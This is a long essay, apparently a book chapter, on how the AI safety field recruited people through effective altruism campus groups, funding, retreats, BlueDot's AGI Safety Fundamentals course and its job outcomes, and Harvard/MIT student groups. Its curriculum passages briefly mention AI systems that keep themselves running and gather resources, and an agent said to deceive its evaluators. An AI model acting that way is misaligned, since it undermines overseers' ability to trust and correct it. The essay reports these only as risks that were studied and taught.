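In 2022 the Centre closed its programme for focus universities, and Open Philanthropy took over the funding. Bergal and Zabel, who announced its new fellowship for organizers, wanted to support a much wider range of groups, at any university. That autumn Open Philanthropy recommended $3.1 million for 116 people, an average of about $27,000. Open Philanthropy puts the total for 2022 to 2024 at about $5.9 million.

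Groups also spent money on comfort. Part of one grant paid for a weekend trip for Harvard participants to a venue that charged about $5,000 a night. A feedback form afterwards asked them how uncomfortable the spending had made them. Trevor Levin, who co-led the university-wide group, compared the spending to what companies spend on recruitment. He told Scott and Wall-Feng that AI safety was an extreme case of a problem that lacked people rather than money.

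### "Bad Omens"

Theo Hawking's *Bad Omens in Current Community Building* (2022) argues that university effective altruism groups were driving away some of the people the movement most needed. Hawking should have been easy to recruit, having read many of the Sequences before university and known about effective altruism for years. But the local group invited students to book a walk with a committee member, who would explain effective altruism and give career advice, and this reminded Hawking of student religious societies.

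The post objects that organizers read out prepared pitches, that some recorded details of private conversations in a contact database without asking, and that people who had known about effective altruism for a few months ran groups. One organizer admitted that if a series of moves could turn a new undergraduate into an AI safety researcher, they would "kind of want to" play them.

Hawking blamed the movement's target of recruiting more "highly engaged" members. Organizers could count these members, but not the people who had thought hard and reached their own conclusions. The quickest way to get an engaged member is to find somebody who agrees at once. Hawking imagined two newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice disputes an assumption in the first session, and leaves after the leaders thank her but ignore her point. Bob has been feeling aimless and is delighted to be told what to do. An organizer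 with one free hour will probably spend it on Bob. If hundreds of organizers make that choice, the movement ends up with few people who can tell when it is wrong.

Hawking accepted that aiming for full commitment made more sense in AI safety than elsewhere, because one person who works on the problem is worth more than a hundred who only think it sounds important. But Hawking also thought that the best AI safety researchers reason unusually well, so a group that puts off careful thinkers could lose the people who would have achieved most.

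It is hard to check any of this, because people who walk out seldom explain why. Hawking suggested offering them pizza in exchange for their opinions. A Cambridge organizer replied with some accidental evidence. At that year's freshers' fair, people at a neighbouring stall had overheard about ten groups of three who had just left the effective altruism stall and were calling it a cult. Two or three thousand people had passed through, so this was a small share, but only of those within earshot. Friends outside the movement told the same organizer that the free books felt like doctrine. (An organizer in Boston lent books instead, which had the further advantage that people felt they ought to finish them.)

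One critic correctly replied that Alice and Bob were invented, and that one could as easily invent a sceptic who joins and an aimless student who goes to another stall. Hawking had a plausible mechanism and a few friends who fitted it, but neither side had figures on who was leaving.

James, of the Global Challenges Project, which supported student groups, agreed with most of the advice but not with the diagnosis. In his experience, organizers were students with a few spare hours a week, and most groups were too chaotic to pursue any target. He thought organizers talked to people who agreed with them because those conversations were easier. More funding would give organizers time for people like Alice if James was right, but would increase the pressure to find people like Bob if Hawking was right.

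### The complaint from Columbia

Dave, who had done the recruiting himself, published his post fifteen months later. In the last week of a programme he led, he asked the five participants which problem was most pressing. Two said global health, one said climate change and two said AI safety, though neither of the last two had any background in AI. He put his effort into getting those two to conferences and workshops and did not follow up with the others. He later thought he should have asked the two why they believed AI safety was the most pressing problem.

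He thought that few members had compared causes for themselves and that many had taken their priorities from 80,000 Hours but would have been embarrassed to admit it. Newcomers who said they cared most about AI safety won approval, while people who disagreed had to explain themselves. One commenter argued that two in five is weak evidence of groupthink. Another asked whether people also need a background in climate science before they can prioritize climate change. That seems a fair reply to the point about expertise, but it doesn't address the unequal burden of proof. A student from another university described the same pattern and felt sure that pretending to care most about AI would secure money from the Centre.

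Dave's other main criticism was of retreats, where newcomers hear confident claims from impressive people for days, with no time to check them and strong reasons to want to fit in. Levin had recommended retreats to other organizers because they gave people who already half agreed time to act on their values. He advised including plenty of one-to-one conversation and something "vulnerable/emotional", and denied that this was manipulation. Parker and Hackett had found that close-knit retreats made even scientists slower to voice doubts. A commenter who had worked with CFAR said that its workshops had been just as intense, but taught ways of thinking and never promoted a cause.

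Dave also called his own pay "outrageous" and doubted that it had made him work harder. A commenter worried that organizers who expect money for promoting AI safety may gradually come to believe in it.

The head of the Centre's university team replied that her team most often turned down groups because their organizers agreed with the ideas without understanding them or the main objections. Interviewers tested for this by putting counterarguments to applicants. She apologized for Dave's experience at the retreat, but thought retreats gave people rare time to think about large decisions, and that people needed other friends to go home to. The Centre now paid stipends only to organizers who asked for them, held back part until the end of the semester, and was considering abolishing them. *Potential Pitfalls in University EA Community Building*, a talk given at EA Global earlier that year and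 later published, had warned organizers against excessive zeal. Her reply shows that the Centre took the complaints seriously, but it is harder to say whether organizers behaved differently afterwards.

### After FTX

In November 2022, between the two posts, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had used billions of dollars of customers' money to cover losses at his trading firm. He was effective altruism's most famous campus recruit. MacAskill met him in 2013, when Bankman-Fried was an MIT student considering work in animal welfare, and persuaded him that he could do more good by making money in finance and giving it away. By June 2022, Bankman-Fried's Future Fund had given $132 million.

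A board member of the Yale group told The Yale Herald that recruitment had become harder. The group lost its office overlooking New Haven Green and met in a basement instead, and in autumn 2023 it dropped its advanced reading programme. Several former members would not talk to the reporter because they were distancing themselves from the movement. The Centre had leased a building in Harvard Square with an $8.9 million grant from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy then put the grant under review, and by spring 2023 the Centre was trying to sublet the building. FTX may not have been the only cause of these difficulties.

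Funding continued nonetheless. In March 2023 Open Philanthropy recommended $687,589 for the Global Challenges Project, partly for a summer programme for group leaders, according to Longterm Wiki's *Global Challenges Project*. The bigger change was that AI safety began to separate from effective altruism. One commenter under Dave's post argued that AI safety had grown large enough to need its own movement, which would leave effective altruism free to return to its original question. Another thought that people who had reached AI safety through effective altruism should not have to leave. Eli Rose announced that Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, would eventually stop taking applications from effective altruism groups, at the end of 2024, and leave them to the Centre. Coefficient Giving's *University Group Funding* now directs AI safety groups to a separate organization.

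The older groups have survived. The Centre for Effective Altruism supported 189 organizers from 34 countries in 2024 (*Updates on CEA's Pilot University Program*, 2024), and Princeton's online summer programme attracted more than 130 sign-ups in 2026 (*College students, you should run a virtual summer EA intro*, 2026).

### Students recruiting students

Campus groups fit the account by McAdam and colleagues much better than forums do. Members saw each other every week, ate together and lived within walking distance of each other. They also brought in their friends. Dave joined after a friend in the Columbia programme told him about it each week. One of Harvard's organizers thought most of the group's applicants came through word of mouth.

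Some students already agreed with effective altruism's ideas before they joined a group. Asavari Saigal joined Yale's programme from India in the summer before her first year, and often attended discussions in the middle of the night. She said it felt less like learning new ideas than like discovering that other people thought the way she did. The group gave students like her company and a next step, but had little need to persuade them.

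The groups lacked the kind of advocate whom Frickel and Gross considered important. The person a student met through a group was usually another undergraduate, who could not supervise a thesis or offer a job. Kuhn's faculty adviser did introduce him to speakers, and the psychologist Joshua Greene later advised Harvard's group. But Kuhn had looked for allies mainly in philosophy, economics, public health and psychology. Those fields suited a club about charity but were much less useful to a student who wanted to do machine learning research.

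Student leaders also graduated, so a club had to find a new president every year or two and might choose someone who had joined the previous spring. The groups therefore depended on conferences and summer fellowships to introduce their members to working researchers. In 2022 two Harvard students founded a separate AI safety team, where members could hear professors talk about machine learning on campus.

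## Reading groups that became courses, 2020–2026

Campus groups were better at interesting students in AI safety than at teaching it to them. In 2020 the only regular AI safety activity in Cambridge was an informal reading group run by Jamie Bernardi. Members read a technical paper or a blog post and met to talk about it. Newcomers often came once, could not follow the discussion and did not return. Experienced members also got little out of the meetings, because they had to keep explaining the same basic ideas.

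The usual advice to beginners elsewhere was to read everything on the Alignment Forum and talk to researchers. But beginners couldn't tell important posts from half-finished ideas. Researchers didn't have time to explain the basics to everybody who asked, and people who were afraid of looking foolish didn't ask.

In November 2020 Dewi Erwan, an organizer in the Cambridge effective altruism group, discussed the problem with Richard Ngo, a doctoral student there who worked on AI alignment. Ngo offered to put the best existing writing in order. They borrowed the format of the introductory programmes at effective altruism groups and called the course AGI Safety Fundamentals. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a machine that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can.)

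An earlier project called RAISE tried to produce an online course on AI safety and failed. Its organizer commented under Ngo's *AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum and application* (2021) that RAISE had tried to write its own teaching materials, while Ngo used what others had already written. The organizer did not think money or senior staff explained the difference in outcome, and could not understand why nobody at RAISE had thought of using existing materials.

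### The course in summer 2021

Between January and March 2021, ten leaders of local AI safety groups tried out the course in two groups of five. Ngo led one group and Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, led the other. Ngo then revised the reading list, and the organizers opened the summer course to anyone online. Erwan expected about 50 applications, but about 260 people applied, perhaps partly because so many people were in lockdown.

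The organizers had advertised on AI safety mailing lists and among effective altruism groups. Most people who took the course over the years had already read a book or a few blog posts on AI safety. Applicants filled in a form and could have a free book. The organizers estimated each person's knowledge of AI safety and machine learning and their career stage, then grouped people at similar levels. They accepted 168 participants and found 28 facilitators to lead discussions. Most of these people lived outside Britain.

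Participants with little background in machine learning started with an introductory talk by Ngo. Each week for the next seven weeks, everyone read for about two hours and then joined a 90-minute video call with about five others and a facilitator. Each group had a private chat channel, and the organizers tried to find another group for anyone who missed a call. Participants could also sign up each week for a one-to-one conversation with a random partner, or attend talks by researchers, which drew about 30 people on average.

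Afterwards, participants had four weeks for an optional project of about ten hours on a subject of their choice, followed by a final meeting to discuss the results. Many wanted more time, expert help or a collaborator.

About 120 of the 168 participants, or 71 per cent, attended at least three quarters of the discussions. Completion later averaged about 75 per cent, while only about 20 per cent of students finish a typical large open online course. The comparison is a little unfair, because anyone can enrol in an open course, whereas the organizers selected these participants from applicants. But the weekly call probably did keep people working. Many participants skipped the written exercises because their facilitators never asked about them.

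### What participants read

The first half of Ngo's late-2021 curriculum covered why someone might expect advanced AI to be dangerous. Participants started with what general intelligence is and how fast AI might advance, then spent a week on goals. It is hard to specify everything one wants a machine to do, a problem known as outer alignment. Even a system trained on the right target may learn a different goal, which is the problem of inner alignment. Almost any goal also gives a machine reasons to keep itself running and acquire resources. The third week covered how such a machine might cause a catastrophe.

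The second half mostly covered possible remedies. Researchers had proposed training systems on human feedback, breaking hard tasks into pieces that people can check, and having AI systems debate each other before a human judge. Others tried to work out what happens inside neural networks, and researchers at MIRI tried to describe intelligent machines mathematically. The last week's reading was on governance. In about 14 hours of reading, participants got an outline of much that Yudkowsky had spent years explaining in essays.

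The course content changed as AI did. By early 2023, according to Reynolds's *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)*, participants spent two weeks on ways to supervise AI systems on tasks people can't easily check, and work like MIRI's had become an alternative to the governance week. The organizers later dropped it. A participant's outline of the 2025 course, *Technical AI Safety*, includes filtering harmful material out of training data, testing models for dangerous abilities, and deceptive behaviour by models. In the 2026 version, according to BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety*, participants choose Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta and study how that company tests its models.

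A beginner can compare a company's published tests with the model's behaviour, but nobody in 2021 could check a chapter about a hypothetical superintelligence this way. The technical course may now give participants less practice questioning the basic case for concern. But most of them first take a separate course, AGI Strategy, on where AI is heading and what would make it go well.

The timetable has also become more flexible. AI Safety Fundamentals' *AI Alignment Fast-Track* offered a version that took about 15 hours, with one discussion a day for five consecutive days. In 2026 a course takes 25 to 40 hours, either in one intensive week or part-time over several weeks. The final project is now a separate course, BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety Project*, in which participants work for 25 hours and report every week to an expert and about eight peers.

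### Where the facilitators came from

The pilot in early 2021 was also meant to train facilitators for later rounds, so the organizers invited people who already led AI safety groups. A course of this kind can in principle supply its own facilitators. With about six participants per facilitator, roughly one graduate in six has to return as a facilitator for the next round to be the same size.

The course grew so fast that even if all ten pilot participants had returned to facilitate in the summer, the organizers would have needed 18 more facilitators. They gave new facilitators a guide with questions for each week and a one-hour workshop where they practised handling a difficult discussion. For early 2022, they offered facilitators $1,000 for eight weeks at two to three hours a week, or roughly $40 to $60 an hour.

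The course was still short of people to lead groups in 2022, which held back its growth. The organizers sent last-minute messages to people they knew, asking whether they or anyone else could lead one. The team became a non-profit in August 2022, according to BlueDot Impact, and later hired Teaching Fellows, who work half-time or more and lead five to ten groups each. Candidates first have to lead a mock discussion. Screening them through written questions had proved harder. BlueDot Impact's *Systems and processes retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* reports that a question about how much of the course content facilitators knew had confused everyone the team interviewed.

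The people who lead these groups are not necessarily researchers. A recent graduate of the course still remembers which parts were confusing but may know little beyond its reading list, while someone who has led ten groups has more practice at noticing when a participant is lost.

### Who finished and who found work

The most detailed evidence on jobs is BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact*. In 2022, 450 people applied and the organizers offered places to 342, at a cost of about £440 each. From the application forms, they estimated that 18 of the 342 were already working on AI safety. About two years later, they looked up everyone's online profiles, sent out a survey, and concluded that 123 of the 342, or 36 per cent, were working on it more or less full-time.

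Of the 105 newcomers to the field, 85 had already written on their application forms that they wanted to work on AI safety. BlueDot credits the course only with helping them enter the field sooner and making them more useful. The other 20 had not, and BlueDot believes most of them would not be in the field without the course. Each of these careers cost about £7,500 if the course was responsible for all 20, or about £30,000 if it was responsible for only five, which is still less than a year's salary for most researchers.

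BlueDot made these judgements about its own course. ChatGPT also launched during this period, and many people then became interested in AI safety without taking any course. In 2022 the organizers did not reliably record attendance, so they can't compare people who came to every discussion with people who accepted a place but rarely came.

The organisers kept better records of later courses. Jones (2024) reports in *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* that 67 per cent of participants attended the eighth session, slightly fewer than in the previous round. Half submitted a project, compared with 17 per cent in February 2023 and 36 per cent in March 2024. BlueDot rated 56 per cent of the projects as high-quality, so about 28 per cent of participants produced a high-quality project.

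BlueDot also advertised to reach people outside its usual networks. Each accepted applicant cost about £228 through LinkedIn and £345 through Twitter. On Reddit, a single application cost nearly £1,600 and the organizers accepted nobody. Advertising can evidently recruit strangers, but the advertising for each one costs a large part of what it cost to teach a participant in 2022.

By November 2026 BlueDot Impact had more than 10,000 alumni and reported that 25 per cent of graduates found "impactful roles" within six months. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 36 per cent from 2022, which allowed about two years and covered only AI safety, whereas BlueDot now also teaches biosecurity.

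### Counting a hundred careers

80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* (2026) estimates how many careers BlueDot might be responsible for. It had reached over 7,000 people, and nearly 1,000 of them now had full-time jobs in AI safety. 80,000 Hours supposed that the courses had made each of these people only around 10 per cent more likely to join the field, and concluded that BlueDot was responsible for the equivalent of nearly 100 careers. The calculation is roughly:

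*careers due to the course = alumni now in the field × share of them who would not be there without it*

80,000 Hours chose the 10 per cent, which nobody had measured, as a cautious figure to show that even a small effect adds up. The result is directly proportional to it.

| Share who would not be in the field without the course | Careers, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 2% | 20 |
| 5% | 50 |
| 10% | 100 |
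| 16% | 160 |
| 50% | 500 |

The 16 per cent comes from BlueDot's own evaluation, in which 20 of the 123 people in the field owed their careers to the course. The share could have risen since then because the course improved, or fallen because there are now many other ways into the field.

"10 per cent more likely" is also ambiguous. If the course multiplied everyone's chance of joining by 1.1, it accounts for about 91 of the 1,000 careers. If it added ten percentage points to each of the 7,000 participants' chances, it accounts for 700. 80,000 Hours arrived at nearly 100, so it meant something like the smaller effect.

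Some of the 1,000 were probably in the field before they took a course. In the 2022 group, 18 of the 123 people (15 per cent) already were. If the 1,000 include the same share, 850 joined afterwards, and a tenth of those is 85 careers.

However, the calculation leaves out people who joined sooner than they otherwise would have. If the 85 people with existing plans in 2022 each started six months earlier, that adds up to about 42 years of work, or roughly one full career.

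Some people in the field had objected to the course from the start because they thought anyone serious could work through the sources alone, as they had. If they were right, the course had the least effect on the people most likely to become good researchers. Jobs are also limited, and 80,000 Hours notes that some draw hundreds of applicants, though it thinks the best candidate is often much better than the second-best. If a graduate takes a job that somebody nearly as good would have filled, the course has done little for the field, even though it has changed both people's careers.

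Researchers could get better data by starting with the people who were turned away. In 2022 the organizers made no offer to 108 applicants, and BlueDot's evaluation doesn't cover what they did next. The organizers thought they had probably rejected many good applicants in 2021, which would help a comparison because applicants just above and just below the cutoff may have been much alike. McAdam used a similar idea when he compared Freedom Summer volunteers with no-shows.

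A lottery among borderline applicants would be better still, but it would have to be large. Detecting an effect as big as BlueDot's own estimate for 2022, a rise from about 30 to 36 per cent in the share working in the field, would take about 1,000 people in each group by the usual rule of thumb. If the course produced only 100 careers among 7,000 participants, a trial would need roughly 9,000 in each group, more people than BlueDot had taught when 80,000 Hours made its estimate. Some applicants who lost the lottery would also read the curriculum online or apply again. A lottery could therefore probably rule out a large effect, but it couldn't distinguish 5 per cent from 10.

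In an October 2026 interview for BlueDot Impact, Erwan estimated that two to three thousand people work full-time to make AI go well. A thousand alumni would be between a third and a half of them, though people in the field rarely name an online course when surveyed about what brought them in. BlueDot Impact's *Startup studio* argues that the field needs 100,000 people by 2030. If courses produced 100 careers for every 7,000 participants, they would have to reach almost seven million people to meet that need alone. BlueDot is also trying to help people start new organizations.

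### Learning the arguments

The organizers also meant the course to change how people thought. In *Applications open for AGI Safety Fundamentals Alignment*, the notice for the February 2023 round, they promised participants space and support to "engage, evaluate and debate these arguments". It is hard to tell from attendance and job figures whether participants learned to assess the arguments or only to repeat them, but a few wrote about it.

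One participant was a data scientist in Finland with a master's degree in computer science and several years' experience in machine learning. She helped run the national effective altruism group, where many of her friends worried about AI, and she could not understand why. She asked the organizers to put her in a group with at least one other person from industry, but they did not. She said little on the first calls and more as the weeks went by, which a facilitator might have seen as good progress.

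After each call, she felt relieved that nobody had noticed anything. She realized she had been playing someone who used the right slang, mentioned the right readings and talked about AI safety as something "we" should work on. She kept her real doubts out of these conversations, so other people's answers could not change them.

Her old university's online course taught students that a machine clever enough to outwit people would also know that nobody wants the Earth turned into paper clips. She had once half accepted this, but she could now explain why it was wrong. A machine can understand what people want without wanting it too. She still had no settled opinion on how important the problem was, and she was afraid to reach one. If the worry was mistaken, the movement she had given years to had made an enormous error, and she might have to leave it. She asked her friends whether they would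 still be her friends if she gave up on the question, and they said they would.

She also asked people what had convinced them. Her friends mostly said they had always found the subject important and had read about it for that reason. On the course's chat she found three people who had worked in machine learning before AI safety. All three named Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which she had found hard to take seriously. These are only a few people, but they fit CFAR's finding that nearly everyone who entered the field after a workshop was interested beforehand.

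Another participant learned the main vocabulary, became more confident in asking questions and got a better sense of where prominent researchers disagree. They wanted more counter-arguments to the standard case for AI risk, and thought some weeks were spent on technical proposals that were little help to someone still trying to judge how large the risk was.

A member of an early group had a better experience. Before the course, this person had assumed that any superintelligent machine must pursue a goal, because popular introductions take it for granted. One of the readings questioned this, and the participant learned to spot the assumption. When Ngo published the revised curriculum, the participant noticed that the required readings now made the same assumption and that a text on the question had become optional. Ngo agreed that this was a serious gap and changed the required reading.

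Ngo also replied to the Finnish data scientist. He guessed that she remained unconvinced largely because she held the arguments to an unusually high standard, and told her to keep doing so. She had objected to a passage that said a simple AI agent had learned to deceive the people evaluating it, because she thought they had just misjudged what they saw. Ngo rewrote the passage to distinguish deliberate deception from behaviour that happens to mislead, and planned simpler follow-up material with less jargon.

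Encouraging people to think for themselves can also go wrong. In *How I Formed My Own Views About AI Safety*, Neel Nanda, who now leads a research team at Google DeepMind, recalls hearing as a newcomer that he had to form his own view of the problem and not just defer to smarter people. He found this so stressful that he almost gave up on entering the field. A beginner who has to produce an independent opinion within a few weeks may well adopt someone else's and call it their own.

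In BlueDot's own 2024 assessment, Jones judged that participants learned about the field very well, and most of those he and his colleagues interviewed could explain the gist of the main techniques. He rated the course okay but not excellent on critical thinking, since participants practised it only indirectly in the discussions. In one popular activity, participants learned different material and taught it to each other, which is a good test of whether someone understands an idea but a weaker test of whether they can find its flaws.

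Jones also considered it a common failure when participants did not grasp the impact of catastrophic risks, and planned to make that session clearer. That was reasonable for an organization that wants people to work on those risks, but an organizer who thinks this way can easily mistake someone who understood the argument and rejected it for someone who needs a better explanation.

### The video call, the forum and the room

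A participant who attended every call in summer 2021 spent ten and a half hours with their group. If six people and a facilitator shared the time equally, each would have spoken for about 13 minutes a week. The median LessWrong user in the 2012 survey spent far more time on the site over a year, but could do so without anyone knowing.

Chris Strahle, who leads discussions for BlueDot Impact, described his method in August 2026. He asks people to keep their cameras on and microphones unmuted, and sometimes calls first on those who haven't spoken. When someone talks for more than a minute or two, he raises his hand. He used to let people who hadn't done the reading listen in silence, but they often came unprepared again, so he now asks them to move to another session. This approach excludes people who only want to read, as many LessWrong users did. Strahle also writes out his own "correct"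 answers to the exercises beforehand so that he can challenge what participants say. This probably sharpens the discussion, as long as he is willing to change his answers.

Participants in 2021 said it helped to be among people who took the danger seriously and didn't treat it as science fiction. They could have found many such people on a forum, but here they also saw each other's faces and heard what the others did for a living.

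Few people on the calls could offer each other jobs or judge each other's research. Ngo and Hubinger had taught everyone in the pilot themselves, which comes close to what Frickel and Gross had in mind. But Ngo and Hubinger could not teach 28 groups, let alone thousands of people a year, so most participants met researchers only at occasional talks.

The groups also fell apart easily. Organizers matched people by knowledge and free hours, so members might live in different countries and had no particular reason to meet after the last call. In 2024 some groups shrank so much that BlueDot disbanded them and moved the remaining members, which several people found frustrating. A chat channel can help members stay in touch. In *Reflections on Lens Academy AI Risk Fundamentals*, a participant in a similar course describes disagreements that continued in the group's chat for days after a call. Student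 groups could avoid the distance problem by running the course on campus, as groups at Harvard and MIT did for about 130 people, according to *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*.

*Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* covers 61 respondents to a survey about the course. Most planned to look for a job, an internship or a fellowship next, and only two planned to seek funding. BlueDot now offers funding itself, including grants of $20,000 to $200,000 for people who want to leave a job and move into the field. Losing a salary was one of the obstacles that used to stop convinced forum readers, and a grant could remove it.

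BlueDot has also started to bring people together in person. BlueDot Impact's *Context Week* describes a four-day experiment in Berkeley, from 31 August to 3 September 2026, with 24 participants. Some were exploring AI safety and others already worked in it. They read primary sources, discussed them in small groups and debated positions that the organizers assigned and that they might not share. They also drafted memos about their career options and talked one to one with people working in the field.

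## AI safety student groups and retreats, 2021–2026

In spring 2022 a few Harvard students began meeting on Monday evenings to eat dinner and read papers about AI safety. Alexander Davies, who founded the group, had started doing machine learning research before he came across the argument that powerful AI might be dangerous. He told The Harvard Crimson in 2023 that he wanted to create the intellectual community he wished he'd had at that point.

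Harvard already had effective altruism groups that discussed AI. *Announcing the Harvard AI Safety Team*, from the summer of 2022, explains why the founders wanted a separate group for AI safety. It could run a more focused programme, advertise itself differently and admit students with other motives. The founders wanted people to see AI safety as an interesting problem as well as an important one, so the website and meetings included a lot of research and fairly little about extinction. Students could now join because they were interested in machine learning, much as some readers had come to Overcoming Bias for the psychology.

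But the new group depended on the older kind of recruiting. Its organizers had just spent a semester handing out *The Precipice* and running dinners and reading groups about existential risk, which they thought explained much of their success. They then wrote individually to people they knew were interested, and nearly all of those people joined. The two groups also shared leaders. Nikola Jurkovic, president of the undergraduate effective altruism group in 2023, was deputy director of the AI safety team a year later.

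### Reading together

Members didn't have to prepare for meetings. They spent about half of each two-hour meeting reading in silence, mostly from printed copies, so everyone had done the reading before the discussion. An organizer messaged most members before most meetings, especially those who might not otherwise come. Occasionally a researcher gave a talk, which the organizers valued mainly because it showed newer members that people really did this work.

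Students had to be considering a career in alignment to get in, because the organizers thought it important that everyone take the subject seriously. The rule probably also kept out students like Hawking's Alice, who would have disputed the assumptions.

In autumn 2022 the group expanded and helped set up another at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). More than 230 people applied for an introductory programme based on Ngo's curriculum, according to *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*. About 130 started and about 60 were still attending near the end of term. The organizers had advertised to advanced mathematics and computer science classes and asked students to recommend the programme to friends they did problem sets with.

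All but one of the discussion leaders had done research on their group's subject, and most were doctoral students. This was a large improvement on the effective altruism programmes, whose leaders often knew only a little more than the participants. It also required more than a dozen organizers, each spending over ten hours a week on the two groups.

Many more people dropped out at MIT than at Harvard. The organizers suggested several reasons: MIT's programme had started later, fewer participants had joined with friends, and MIT students might dislike reading groups. MIT's group also had no office and met in classrooms across campus, while Harvard's members had a place to work and socialize between meetings. The same team ran both programmes with the same curriculum in the same city, so the difference fits the research on friends and recruitment quite well, but the late start could also explain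 it.

The organizers also thought they had put the readings in a bad order. Many participants' favorite topic was research on what happens inside neural networks, but it didn't come up until the seventh and eighth weeks, after many others had left.

### Members and their research

By March 2023 Harvard's group had 35 members from Harvard and MIT, and about 50 more students were taking its introductory programme. A year later it had about 60 members and a new name, the AI Safety Student Team (AISST), according to Harvard Magazine's *Strategic Planning* (2024). A donor paid for its office in Harvard Square, though the university had not yet recognized it as a student organization.

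In autumn 2022 the Harvard and MIT groups also paired 20 students with mentors, giving them a way to move from reading into research. An organizer wrote in the comments that most of the value was in learning, and that he had warned students some of the projects he proposed were unlikely to help with alignment. He advised a new group in California not to start research projects without experienced mentors, because a frustrating project might put students off AI safety altogether.

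AISST (2024) counted more than 24 papers and policy works that its members had released since that June. The count includes work by postdoctoral researchers and doctoral students who would have published anyway, as well as three papers about medical scans. But undergraduates led or contributed substantially to many of the others. Members had also gone on to a doctorate at Stanford, an internship at METR (which tests AI models for dangerous abilities), and jobs at Anthropic and OpenAI.

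The founders worried from the start that some of the students the group drew into AI might later help build harmful systems. They thought this risk was serious and were trying to reduce it, but a student group has little control over what its members do ten years later.

Jurkovic and Gabriel Wu, the group's director, also surveyed 326 Harvard undergraduates. About 40 per cent agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Students who worry about AI may have been more likely to respond, but evidently far more students agreed than belonged to the group, as with the Dutch opposition to cruise missiles.

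### Retreats and bootcamps

The Harvard and MIT groups held two retreats in autumn 2022, which 85 people attended. Guests came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Open Philanthropy and Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory in Berkeley. Several participants at each retreat told the organizers that they were significantly more likely to go into AI safety as a result. People often feel this way just after a good retreat, and the organizers wrote their report too soon to know what these participants did next.

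MIT's group, MAIA, says the two groups still run a joint workshop every semester. Columbia's group, CAIAC, says its members heard talks in the Massachusetts woods in April 2025 by two professors, and by researchers from OpenAI, METR, Anthropic and Redwood. The Anthropic researcher was Sam Marks, who had organized the introductory programme at Harvard and MIT in 2022. Former students of the phage course had similarly returned to Cold Spring Harbor.

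Participants also pick up attitudes that the reading lists don't cover. A student who blogs as edwardf8 went to an MIT workshop in 2026, where a professor advised them to start a doctorate only if they had something they badly needed to teach others. A Redwood researcher told the same student to be critical of AI companies but not of the people who work there.

Students also travelled to California. The San Francisco Bay Area had many events in one two-week stretch of summer 2022. A commenter on the announcement of a conference called Future Forum (2022) listed some of them and thought the full number might be twice as high. Some events were by invitation only. That year's workshops included Icecone, about risks from AI, and Impact Generator, a small series about global catastrophes. The Global Challenges Project ran three-day workshops on existential risk in 2022 and paid students' expenses.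 It was still running them in 2025, with six planned that year in Boston, Oxford and Berkeley.

Redwood ran longer and more technical bootcamps, including MLAB, where participants learned practical machine learning, and REMIX, where they studied the inner workings of neural networks. Harvard and MIT students planned their own version of MLAB for January 2023.

### Three students from Harvard

In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Asya Bergal (2026) published nine people's accounts of how they came to work on AI safety. Bergal helps decide which recruitment programmes Coefficient Giving funds, and she wrote the post to persuade more people to run them. She acknowledged cherry-picking the cases to some extent, and she considers all nine people's work valuable. The AI model Claude summarised most of the stories, and Bergal followed each of these summaries with the person's own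 words about what had mattered most.

Adam Kaufman had thought from an early age that superintelligent AI would be frightening, but he assumed nobody would build it in his lifetime. At Harvard he joined the introductory reading group, thought the people were extremely cool and made most of his close friends there. At a retreat he met Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, and they talked in a hot tub. Kaufman applied to MATS, a research fellowship, which he spent at Redwood, and he took time off from Harvard to stay. He has worked there since, and thinks he probably wouldn't have the job without that conversation with Shlegeris.

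Gabriel Wu received a copy of *The Precipice* as a first-year student, before the AI safety team existed, and joined seven to ten people who met weekly in a dining hall to talk about existential risk. They urged him to apply for things, including REMIX. Wu felt that the students "believed in me and wanted to make sure that I didn't get lost". He got to know the people at Constellation, a shared office in Berkeley for AI safety researchers, through REMIX, and then applied for an internship at Redwood. He now works on alignment at OpenAI.

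Wu had also talked to Harvard Magazine two years earlier, while still a student. He recalled telling another member, Naomi Bashkansky, that he would probably end up in academia. She replied that he was one of the few people who could make a difference and had a duty to do so, even if academia was more comfortable. This supports his later account, because he wasn't yet looking back on a successful career. It also shows that the encouragement could be forceful.

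Max Nadeau, the Harvard group's first deputy director, had believed since high school that human-level AI was coming, but did not know that anyone was working on making it safe. At Harvard he met people who were, and one of them put him in touch with the organizers of the Impact Generator workshop, who later invited him. Nadeau called his going "extremely random". At the workshop he talked to Tao Lin, who offered him a job as a teaching assistant at Redwood's bootcamp and gave him three weeks to learn the material. Nadeau had expected to be in California for three days but stayed for six weeks. The teaching led to an internship at Redwood, where he got to know Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, who had offered him a job by the time he graduated.

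Even if Nadeau is right about the luck, an able student who already cared about AI and lived among people in the field might well have met another employer a few months later. But there may also be many students like him who never got an invitation and now do something else. Nobody has collected the stories of the other people at these events, including any who talked to Shlegeris and never heard from him again.

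All three had some interest in the subject before they met anyone who could employ them, so that interest didn't come entirely from the groups and retreats. But Kaufman thought he probably wouldn't have seriously considered working on AI safety without friends who planned to do so. Bergal speculated that this is common, and that in-person events lead people to seriously consider a career change they had previously thought about in a rather detached way, often online. This is close to the last of the three functions that Passy found friends serve for a recruit.

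Generous spending on participants could also persuade them. Aric Floyd, who now presents videos about AI, left the Icecone workshop convinced that he should do something about the problem. He thought the organizers had spent an absurd amount on each participant, and he took this as a sign that thinking about AI was worth his time, though the cost of a workshop is not evidence about AI.

### How Stanford students started MATS

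In 2018 Paul Edwards, a Stanford fellow who had studied nuclear war and climate change, and Steve Luby, a professor of medicine there, helped develop a first-year course on preventing human extinction. They later launched the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) with more than $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy. SERI supported student research and held an annual conference. Oliver Zhang and Viktor Warlop worked on its summer programmes and hackathons. According to ARM Fund's *Viktor Warlop, Oliver Zhang*, they also ran the first round of a new fellowship, the ML Alignment Theory Scholars programme (MATS). Bergal notes that full-time students started MATS.

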